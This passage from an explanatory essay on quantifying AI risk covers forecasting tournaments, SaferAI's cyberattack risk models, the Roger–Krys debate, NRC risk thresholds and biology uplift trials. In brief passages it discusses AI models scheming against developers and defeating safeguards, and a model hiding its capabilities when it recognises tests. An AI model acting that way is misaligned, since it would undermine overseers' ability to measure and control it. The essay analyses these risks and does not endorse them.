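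A smaller event that is informative about the larger one is hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". An event that kills 50 people might come from a software error in a power grid or from a cyberattack, the causes that the institute's panel mentioned most often. Kauk's language models overwhelmingly gave loss of control as the expected cause of the worst outcome, and a forecaster could be excellent at predicting power-grid accidents without knowing anything about loss of control.

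The test also has to be an event on which the two groups' forecasts differ. The panel's median expert put the chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. If an outsider trusts the two groups equally at first and the disaster happens, the outsider's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 53% (70 ÷ 132). The Olympiad result was far more useful, because experts had given it 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The same calculation raises confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%, but only on the question of how fast AI improves.

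More serious disasters may be more like a catastrophe, but they are rare. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If AI had those abilities and the yearly chance stayed constant, the probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86% at 1.5% a year and 97% at 0.3%. Ten years without one would therefore favor the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.13 to 1.

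A smaller disaster can also change the risk it is meant to help measure. Some members of the institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. After such an event, someone could reasonably raise their estimate of the larger risk because AI had proved dangerous, or lower it because governments had acted.

Questions on which the two sides already disagree are more promising. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Neither answer would settle how likely such an AI is to cause a catastrophe.

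## Whether breaking a risk into steps improves the number

Most forecasters in these surveys estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly. An assessor can instead estimate each step required for the harm to occur and calculate the overall risk from those estimates. SaferAI's researchers tried this on cyberattacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments.

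### From test scores to dollars

Each model calculates the expected damage per year from one kind of attack:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The table applies this formula to invented figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
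| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $72 million | 2.88 |

No factor in the table rises by more than 60%, but the total nearly triples because the factors multiply. The study therefore uses logarithms to measure each factor's share of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for 44% (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2.88).

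The researchers split the chance of success further, using a standard list of 14 objectives that attackers may have to achieve. For each kind of attack, they left out the objectives it does not depend on and assumed that the attack fails if the attacker misses any of the others.

They took the figures without AI mostly from a period before criminals widely used AI, and had a specialist review each model. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues describe a test of one such reviewer. They sent him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read the figures critically, but it was a small test of one person.

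To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws that companies paid people to find. The researchers matched each factor to the benchmark that seemed more relevant and chose five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably do. Depending on the factor, the experts then estimated how many criminals would attack, how often a given step would work, or how much damage a successful attack would cause. The researchers can use these answers to convert a model's test score into an estimate of risk, even for models that don't exist yet.

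This is a lot to infer from a test score. Some of the attacks depend on deceiving people, for example, but neither benchmark measures how well AI can do that. Jakub Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, says experts sometimes objected that a task had little to do with the step they had to estimate. He thinks relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach.

The final step is to combine the answers by random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The researchers fit a probability distribution to these answers. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results show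 how likely the experts as a group consider different amounts of expected damage. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, whereas the 1.6% in the essay contest on AI risk combined different people's opinions.

### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario had ten factors, each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates with reasons. They did this twice, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

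Some answers suggest the experts found the task hard. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability on one factor. That expert may have judged the tasks irrelevant to the factor, but identical estimates break the pattern the method relies on.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Someone who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues has some reason to be less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, who was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it. A confident dissenter can be right, so this tests consistency rather than accuracy.

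The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. The resulting totals were so skewed that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A few very high estimates therefore have a large effect on the expected damage.

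For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts. They gave the model five personas, each with its own specialty and background, and averaged or sampled from the answers as they would with people. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

To test this, they also ran the personas on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total added risk could differ more than tenfold.

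Moderate disagreements can produce a gap that large. Three of the four main factors (attackers, attempts and damage) are quantities. If the AI's figure for each were 54% lower than the humans', the product would be about 90% lower (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10). Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace experts in this kind of calculation.

The personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five came from the same AI model. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, even though under the instructions the imagined AI could do both. For two of the nine scenarios, their answers implied that late-2025 AI reduced the risk. Human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The personas' uncertainty followed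 no clear pattern.

The tenfold gap does not show that the AI was wrong. Nobody knows the true figures, and nine volunteers, some of whom made visible mistakes, are a weak standard. Murray and colleagues summarize earlier tests in which the AI recognized which tasks were harder, responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defenses, and closely matched one of two groups of human experts. They also point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

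The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They had not compared any of the nine models with real incidents at publication, and nobody appears to have done so since. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, held a workshop with 22 experts. In 2026 they still listed validation as an open problem, along with how finely to divide a risk and how to question experts about it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) continues the work on AI panels for estimating cyber risk, but focuses on how to evaluate the panels rather than on applying them to new risk models. SaferAI has begun to extend its own method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

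### Asking for the total instead

When SaferAI presented the study on the forum LessWrong, a commenter doubted that the multiplication made the estimate more accurate. The commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, suggested describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year.

Roger's main objection was that a fixed chain of steps leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defense, and governments may step in before the damage becomes extreme. Criminals may also run out of easy victims. Someone who estimates the total can allow for all of this without modeling it.

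The study allows for some of these reactions. The researchers asked how many attackers there would be at each level of AI ability, so an expert who expected a rush of new criminals could include them in that answer. But two assumptions raise the estimate. The researchers held defenses constant, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt new technology faster than defenders, and they assumed that criminals have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, with no working safeguards.

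Krys replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on the answers more readily. He cited a textbook on questioning experts, *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions led to better estimates. But he acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of model. He was also unsure whether the benefit of narrow questions would remain once the answers were combined.

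Roger disputed that easier agreement is an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organizers chose that structure, so the final figure rests on a model that many of the experts might reject, and their disagreement doesn't show. Krys answered that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind, and that narrow questions separate such misunderstandings from real disagreement. He conceded that the different scenarios might average out, as errors often do in a crowd of forecasters. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI had not tested whether they do.

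The companion paper gives Roger's side some support. Murray and colleagues warn that experts can picture different mechanisms even when answering the same narrow question, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack. They also note that an expert estimating a broad outcome can consider routes that nobody has written down, whereas a detailed model will inevitably miss some. They therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than asking experts to estimate the whole step.

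A better argument from Krys is that the chain shows where the risk comes from. A government with a single figure for ransomware losses can't tell whether to spend money on catching criminals, blocking attacks or helping victims recover. In the invented example above, it could see that the rise in the chance of success mattered most. The chain should also show researchers which uncertainty to reduce first, but it helped little here because all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

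Direct questions can provide some of this information too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic and how certain safeguards would change it. An official can see how much the experts think a safeguard would help without anyone modeling the steps in between. But a skeptic has less to check than with a chain of estimated steps.

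The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Roger wants experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models where useful, so that the forecasts are easier to audit. He would use the answers to narrow questions as evidence for an overall judgment instead of calculating the total from them mechanically. Krys hopes to collect both direct and step-by-step estimates and use the direct ones to find where the chain of steps is unrealistic, but SaferAI has not had the time or money to pay enough experts. The comparison would show whether the two estimates conflict, but not which one is wrong.

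### When the steps depend on one another

Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which works half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 3.1% if the steps are independent, but 50%, or 16 times higher, if they always succeed or fail together. The second case would occur if half of all attackers were skilled enough for every step and the other half for none. The five individual figures are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't work out from them which total is right.

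The correct calculation uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have worked:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

With the two kinds of attacker, the first figure is 50% and the other four are 100%, because anyone who gets past the first step must be skilled. Multiplying the five figures gives the correct answer, 50%. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional figures like these, so its method does not simply assume that the steps of an attack are independent.

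This method relies on experts to update their picture of the attacker at each step. An expert who imagines a typical attacker afresh each time will answer 50% five times, which multiplies to about 3%. SaferAI also asks experts to assume only that the previous step worked. This is enough if nobody can complete that step without completing all the earlier ones, but the researchers acknowledge that real attacks do not always follow the order in their list.

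Roger has pointed out the same trap in estimates of AI takeover. An analyst might multiply the chance that an AI model is scheming (secretly working against its developers) by the chance that it would then defeat their safeguards. But a model that was scheming unnoticed would probably be more capable and subtle than its developers had thought. Something might also have gone badly wrong in training, and the same mistake could have weakened the safeguards. The second probability should therefore be higher than an analyst would guess from the safeguards alone.

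Dependence between the main factors is harder to deal with. For instance, SaferAI's risk models treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success once the AI's test scores are known. In an invented example, experts think an AI model with given scores is equally likely to help criminals a little or a lot, and criminals attack more often if it helps a lot.

| | AI helps a little | AI helps a lot | Average |
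|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 250 | 130 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1,500 × 6% = 90 successful attacks, but the true average is 130. The estimate is nearly a third too low because it doesn't account for more criminals adopting a method when it works.

Defenders' responses can make the estimate too high instead of too low. If companies protect themselves better when attacks are frequent, 2,500 attempts might succeed 2% of the time and 500 attempts 10% of the time. Both cases lead to 50 successful attacks, but multiplying the averages, 1,500 attempts and 6%, still gives 90, almost twice the correct figure. Roger's two omissions push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect.

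Statistical tools can link factors in this way, but someone has to estimate how strong the links are. Krys worries that estimating the links poorly could do more harm than leaving them out. A person who estimates the overall risk directly has to allow for the same links, and may do it badly without anyone noticing.

An estimate built from a chain of steps can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the harm. If the modeled steps give an attacker a 3% chance of success and an unrelated route gives a 2% chance, the combined chance is about 5% (1 − 0.97 × 0.98). Analysts often add an allowance for missing routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, and its study does not cover entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate the total when rare, extreme losses account for much of the damage, as the $2 billion year did in the hospital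 example. Assuming fixed defenses and leaving out safeguards make the estimate too high, so it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

### An experiment to compare the two methods

Researchers could compare the methods by randomly assigning cybersecurity specialists to two groups. Both would read the same description of a type of attack and of the AI available to criminals. One group would estimate the factors and steps, and the other would estimate only the total. Both groups should have the same amount of time and discussion, because otherwise the first group might forecast better only because it thought for longer.

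Both groups would have to forecast something that researchers can observe. Victims often conceal attacks and criminals rarely publish their failures, so researchers may never know the true number of attacks. The groups could predict a figure that a particular source will publish a year later, such as how much insurers paid small companies for ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that AI and criminal activity change at the same time, which makes it hard to connect a change in attacks to a particular level of AI. To reduce this problem, the groups could give separate forecasts for several levels of AI ability, and researchers would score the forecast for the level closest to what AI could do that year.

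A single result would prove little, since either group could be lucky. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would come closer in at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 4% of the time, so such a result would be fairly convincing. Researchers could get 20 comparisons by using different industries, countries and types of attack. But a police operation or widespread software flaw could affect many of these comparisons in the same year, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment over several years.

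They should also check the individual steps. In a controlled uplift study, some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the AI helps. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for such studies before they take place. It also forecasts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can do every task on BountyBench, and expects such a rise to be visible in security companies' data.

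If the step estimates proved accurate but the calculated total did not, the fault would lie in how the model joins the steps or in what it leaves out, as Roger suspects. A model can also produce an accurate total from inaccurate steps if the errors cancel out. That result would be easier to misread, because a government that trusted the model to show which step of an attack to defend against could still choose the wrong one.

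## Whether comparisons hold when absolute figures do not

SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyberattack models, but Murray and colleagues think the models can still help people set priorities. A regulator checking whether a risk is below a limit needs a figure that is roughly right, or at least not too low. Someone comparing two risks to see which is larger, and how many times larger, can use poor estimates if both are wrong in the same way.

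### Errors that cancel

In the invented example from the previous section, 50 criminal groups did $25 million of damage a year without AI, and 60 groups did $72 million with it. Suppose the analyst counted ten times too many groups, and there are really 5 without AI and 6 with it. A regulator has set a limit of $50 million a year.

| | Analyst's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without AI | $25 million | $2.5 million |
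| Damage with AI | $72 million | $7.2 million |
| Multiplied by | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Damage added by AI | $47 million | $4.7 million |
| Within the limit? | No | Yes |

The analyst is right that AI nearly triples the damage, but the regulator would wrongly conclude that the damage exceeds the limit. The estimate of the damage that AI adds is also ten times too high. A safeguard that prevented all of the added damage for $10 million a year would seem worth the money, but would cost twice as much as it saved.

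In general, if the estimate without AI is k₀ times the true figure and the estimate with AI is k₁ times the true figure, then

estimated ratio = true ratio × (k₁ ÷ k₀).

The ratio is correct whenever the two errors are equal, however large they are.

Leaving out a fixed amount of damage has the opposite effect. If the analyst had the number of groups right but overlooked a kind of attack that costs $30 million a year with or without AI, the true totals would be $55 million without AI and $102 million with it. AI would still add $47 million, as the analyst thought, but it would multiply the damage by only 1.85. Analysts therefore need some idea of what they got wrong before choosing between a ratio and a difference.

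### Errors that don't cancel

A ratio of two risk estimates is wrong if the error grows with the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues found that, for ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts and the AI personas started from the same baseline, but the gap between their estimates widened as the imagined AI became more capable. Comparisons between today's AI and much more capable future systems are therefore especially doubtful.

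An overlooked attack also distorts the ratio if it is possible only with AI. If the missing $30 million in damage occurs only with AI, the total rises from $25 million without AI to $102 million with it. That is about a fourfold increase instead of 2.88 times, and the original difference is $30 million too small. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favored scenarios that were common in the past. Experts had suggested new combinations to them, such as AI agents attacking self-driving vehicles with AI worms. The researchers thought such attacks were probably a small part of the risk over the 12 months their models cover, but the models can't be used to test that judgment.

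Some risks have no usable baseline for comparison. If no amateur attacks the control systems of a uranium processing plant today, the baseline is zero and no ratio exists. Loss of control over AI has no baseline because it can't happen without AI. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline to become harder to measure as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to rely on controlled uplift studies.

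### When AI seemed to reduce the harm

SaferAI's study also shows how mixing methods can affect a comparison. For eight of the nine scenarios, the baselines came from incident data and case studies, while the figures compared with them came from AI personas. In two of those eight, espionage by the most capable governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, late-2025 AI seemed to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think two causes combined to produce this result.

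The personas expected AI tools to get in the attackers' way and sometimes mislead them. A 10% fall in each of the four main factors lowers the total by 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and all four did fall in the espionage scenario. It is odd to predict that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, who can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. The personas acknowledged that governments with such attackers could probably limit the problem.

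The other cause was the shape of the ranges. Some baselines had a long tail of high values. The personas saw these ranges, but often returned narrower and more symmetric ones. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the study used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars per attack.

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
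|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 4.0 |
| With AI | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The most likely damage rises by 20%, but the mean falls by 70% because the very high values have disappeared. The persona might have had no reason to think AI made those values less likely.

The same problem lowered individual factors in three of the scenarios where total risk rose, but increases in other factors outweighed it. Those totals may therefore also be too low. The researchers investigated the two falls because they looked wrong, but a doubling that should have been a fourfold rise would probably not have been noticed. Such errors would be less likely if the same people estimated both sides of a comparison by the same method. Analysts can also check whether the most likely value and the mean move in the same direction.

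### Safeguards, models and forecasts

Comparisons work well for choosing between safeguards against the same attack. If one safeguard halves ransomware losses and another cuts them by a fifth at the same cost, the first is better whatever the losses are. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of annual damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. They suggest agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either estimate.

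Comparing safeguards against different attacks is harder. Suppose a model estimates yearly losses of $100 million from ransomware and $120 million from email fraud. Halving the ransomware losses would save $50 million, more than the $36 million saved by cutting email fraud losses by 30%. But if the model overestimates ransomware losses tenfold and is right about email fraud, the first safeguard saves only $5 million.

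A defender might also use the comparison to decide which step of an attack to block. In SaferAI's models, AI appeared to help most with three of the 14 standard objectives: getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. In some scenarios, however, AI appeared to lower the chance of getting in. Murray and colleagues suspect that the same problems with the AI estimators caused this result, which gives defenders reason to be cautious about relying on the ranking.

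A company can compare a new AI model with its predecessor by giving both the same tests. If the tests are easier than real attacks, both scores will be too high, but the comparison may still be informative. However, it will show little difference if both models solve nearly every task. It can also make the new model look safer than it is if that model recognizes tests more often and hides what it can do. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, have similar strengths and weaknesses. An unrealistic task affects both groups, but the result will exaggerate the uplift if AI helps more with exercises than with real attacks.

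Repeated forecasts can be informative even if all of them are too high. If a group always gives three times the true probability, its estimate will still double when the risk doubles. This works only if the questions and the forecasters stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats both its expert survey and its AIRO forecasts. Kauk found that more expensive AI models gave higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so AIRO's forecast could rise just because its operators had replaced one model with another.

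Deadlines also complicate comparisons between forecasts made at different times. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year will give it about a 4% chance four years before the deadline and about 2% two years before it. If they still say 4% with two years left, their estimate of the yearly risk has doubled.

Analysts can also compare the uncertain inputs of a single model to decide what to research next. Suppose the number of attackers could be anywhere from 30 to 120 and the chance of success anywhere from 6% to 9%. In a model that multiplies its factors, the first range can change the result by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of only 1.5, whatever the damage per attack, so better data on the number of attackers would help more. This comparison can mislead if an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, because an uncertain input may then look settled.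 Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If they do, the model is consistent, though it may still be inaccurate.

They also argue that a low estimate, or one that gives only the direction of a change, may be enough to rank safeguards, while enforcing a limit may require a cautious upper bound. Many current models cover only some of the routes to harm, so their totals are in effect lower bounds. If such a total is above the limit, the regulator has good reason to act, but if it is below, the regulator still doesn't know whether the system complies.

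### Ten releases, each 20% riskier

Comparing two risks doesn't show whether either is acceptable. An AI model half as dangerous as its predecessor could still be too dangerous to release, while a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk might not matter. Murray and colleagues want to put AI risks in context by comparing them with better-studied risks in other industries. But that requires a reasonably accurate figure for AI, because an estimate of AI risk and a count of plane crashes don't share errors that would cancel out in the comparison.

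The same limitation applies to catastrophic risks. Two officials who put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% and 0.1% could agree on which of two equally expensive safeguards would reduce it more, but still disagree about whether to buy either.

A company that judges each release only against the last can also allow a large increase without noticing. Suppose its policy permits any model that raises expected damage by no more than 25% over the previous one. It then makes ten releases, each of which raises the damage by 20%. All ten comply, but together they multiply the damage by

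1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

If the original model caused $100 million of damage a year, annual damage more than doubles by the fourth release and reaches $619 million by the tenth. The tenth release alone adds $103 million, more than the original model caused. Several companies could together produce the same increase if each compared its new model with the most dangerous one already on the market.

Errors build up in the same way if they don't cancel. If each release raises the risk by 20% but the company's tests show a 10% rise, the error in any one comparison is small. After ten releases, though, the company would believe that the risk had risen 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰) when it had risen 6.2-fold (1.2¹⁰).

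The company could avoid this by comparing every release with the original model. The second release would then fail, because it is 44% more dangerous than the original. But the policy makes sense only if the original model's risk was acceptable, and deciding that requires judging the absolute level of risk. The reference can also go out of date. As criminals and their targets change, the damage the original model once caused becomes a poor guide to what it would cause now.

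### How American regulators judge a change to a reactor

American nuclear regulators consider changes in risk, but also the total risk. A plant owner may want to alter something the regulator has approved, for example by testing certain valves less often. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the owner can estimate how much this would increase the frequency of core damage.

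| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change even if nobody has calculated the total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Even a change in the first row must leave the plant with enough layers of protection and safety margin. If the total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC wants the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it. The NRC treats the cutoffs as approximate and examines proposals near them more closely.

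Estimating the change in risk is easier than estimating the total because most of the plant stays the same. Accidents that don't involve the valves contribute equally before and after, so mistakes about them cancel when the analyst subtracts one figure from the other. NRC therefore expects owners to face fewer uncertain assumptions when only the change in risk matters. But if the analysis leaves out some conditions, such as periods when the reactor is shut down, owners must show that the modification doesn't disproportionately affect accidents in those conditions. They can also design the modification to have no effect on anything the analysis omits.

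The cutoffs are amounts rather than percentages, which helps prevent growth like that in the ten-release example. Suppose a plant starts with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 and makes ten changes that each raise it by 20%. The tenth would add slightly more than 1 in 100,000, so the NRC would not normally consider it. But fifty changes that each added 0.9 in a million would all fall in the first row, for a total increase of 45 in a million, nearly half the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

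A 1997 NRC staff paper quotes a draft principle that required both increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" to be small. The 2018 guide asks owners whose figures approach the cutoffs to report the combined effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk. Tracking cumulative effects could become more important under a proposal described in 2026 NRC slides. The proposal would amend the rule for changes that owners can make without the NRC's approval, allowing them to use quantitative results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency.

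An AI regulator could copy the three rows, but fewer errors would cancel out, because a new AI model may be better at every step of an attack. Changing a valve-testing schedule affects one part of a reactor. Jackson and colleagues note that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is better at writing malicious software is probably also better at evading detection. For increases in the middle row, the company would also need a defensible estimate of the total risk, even though comparisons are meant to make that estimate unnecessary.

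## Which AI risks can be quantified

American regulators can ask a nuclear plant owner for the total risk of core damage because reactors have decades of operating records and core damage is a clearly defined accident. Similar evidence exists for some AI risks but is almost absent for others, so the best way to state a risk may depend on the risk.

### What a number needs behind it

A risk estimate is informative only if different evidence would have changed it. The most direct evidence is past cases. An analyst who counts 100 similar incidents in a year can estimate the underlying rate to within about 20%. With only two incidents in 30 years, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the observed rate to nearly four times as high.

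Many catastrophes have no past cases at all. If a disaster has a yearly probability p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Eighty years without an event rule out only a yearly chance above about 3.7%. Showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take 3,000 years without one.

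Analysts of rare disasters need other evidence. Small harms may come before large ones and show how fast the danger is growing. Or researchers may know the pathway to the disaster well enough to measure each step, as Rasmussen's team did with valves and pumps. To estimate the expected harm, analysts also need a unit, such as deaths or dollars. Without one, they can still estimate the chance of a defined event.

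Past measurements help estimate next year's risk only if attackers, defenders and AI models keep behaving in roughly the same way. Analysts also need feedback that exposes their mistakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is difficult for catastrophes, because analysts can validate a risk model only by comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

The table applies these six conditions to four groups of AI risks. The ratings are rough judgments, and the reasons for them follow.

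| Condition | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks | Loss of control | Damage to rights or public debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many, but victims hide some | Few | No catastrophe | Many for discrimination |
| Small harms first | Usually | Not reliably | Unknown | Often |
| Known pathways | Mostly | Partly | Mostly hypothetical | Partly |
| Unit of harm | Dollars | Deaths | Deaths, for some outcomes | None agreed |
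| Stable behavior | For months at most | Intentions can shift suddenly | Models may act differently in tests | Varies |
| Feedback | Frequent but incomplete | On laboratory steps, rarely on attacks | Little | Slow and partial |

### Cyberattacks

In the June 2025 Oxford memo that proposed risk tiers, Caputo and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where risks may be quantifiable, for three reasons. Security specialists have managed these risks for years, so there is a baseline for measuring the effect of AI. Minor harms are also likely to come before major ones, because attackers with improving AI will be able to break into weak systems before well-defended ones. And organizations already report many incidents, which Caputo and colleagues call "practical evaluations" of what AI can do.

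The second reason is more convincing for criminals than for governments. A criminal who finds a way into hospital computers will probably use it soon, but a government that can get into an enemy's power grid may keep that secret until a war. Years of small losses may therefore give no warning of a large one.

Incident reports also have gaps. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI was involved, and sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in risk. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every year and victims report 20% of them, the official count is 200. If a new law raises the reporting rate to 30%, the count rises to 300, and an analyst could mistake the 50% increase for an effect of AI.

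Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, sometimes within a single attack that lasts for weeks, so a model of one typical attack may not stay accurate for even 12 months. Analysts can add these responses to the model, but each new factor may depend on all the others, and doubling the factors from five to ten raises the number of possible links between pairs from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping models simpler and updating them after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. They doubt that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

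Cyberattacks still come closest to meeting the six conditions, at least for ordinary crime, which causes measurable losses every year. There is no comparable record for attacks that cause months-long blackouts.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

Researchers can measure whether AI helps people with the skills needed for a biological attack without waiting for an attack to happen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble parts of the process of building a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The AI models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers.

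Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

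The same generation of AI helped far more with biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results. An assessor who used the uplift from this study instead of the laboratory trial would multiply the risk by a factor about three times as large.

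The two experiments measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift on written tests with uplift in a laboratory, and recommends measuring planning, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the available evidence, in which AI helps a lot with information, less with design, and by a small and uncertain amount with the whole process. One likely reason is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

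The trial also gave participants their materials and did not require them to combine the tasks into one project, so it left out some of what an attacker would have to do. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because AI models and people's skill at using them keep improving. The models they tested are now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that models with strong test scores did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025, but weak evidence about how much AI can help novices today.

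### From uplift to the chance of an attack

Even a perfect trial would leave out whether anyone wants to carry out an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to fill this gap for attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. In simplified form, the model is

yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ people able to build a virus × share who try × chance that it spreads.

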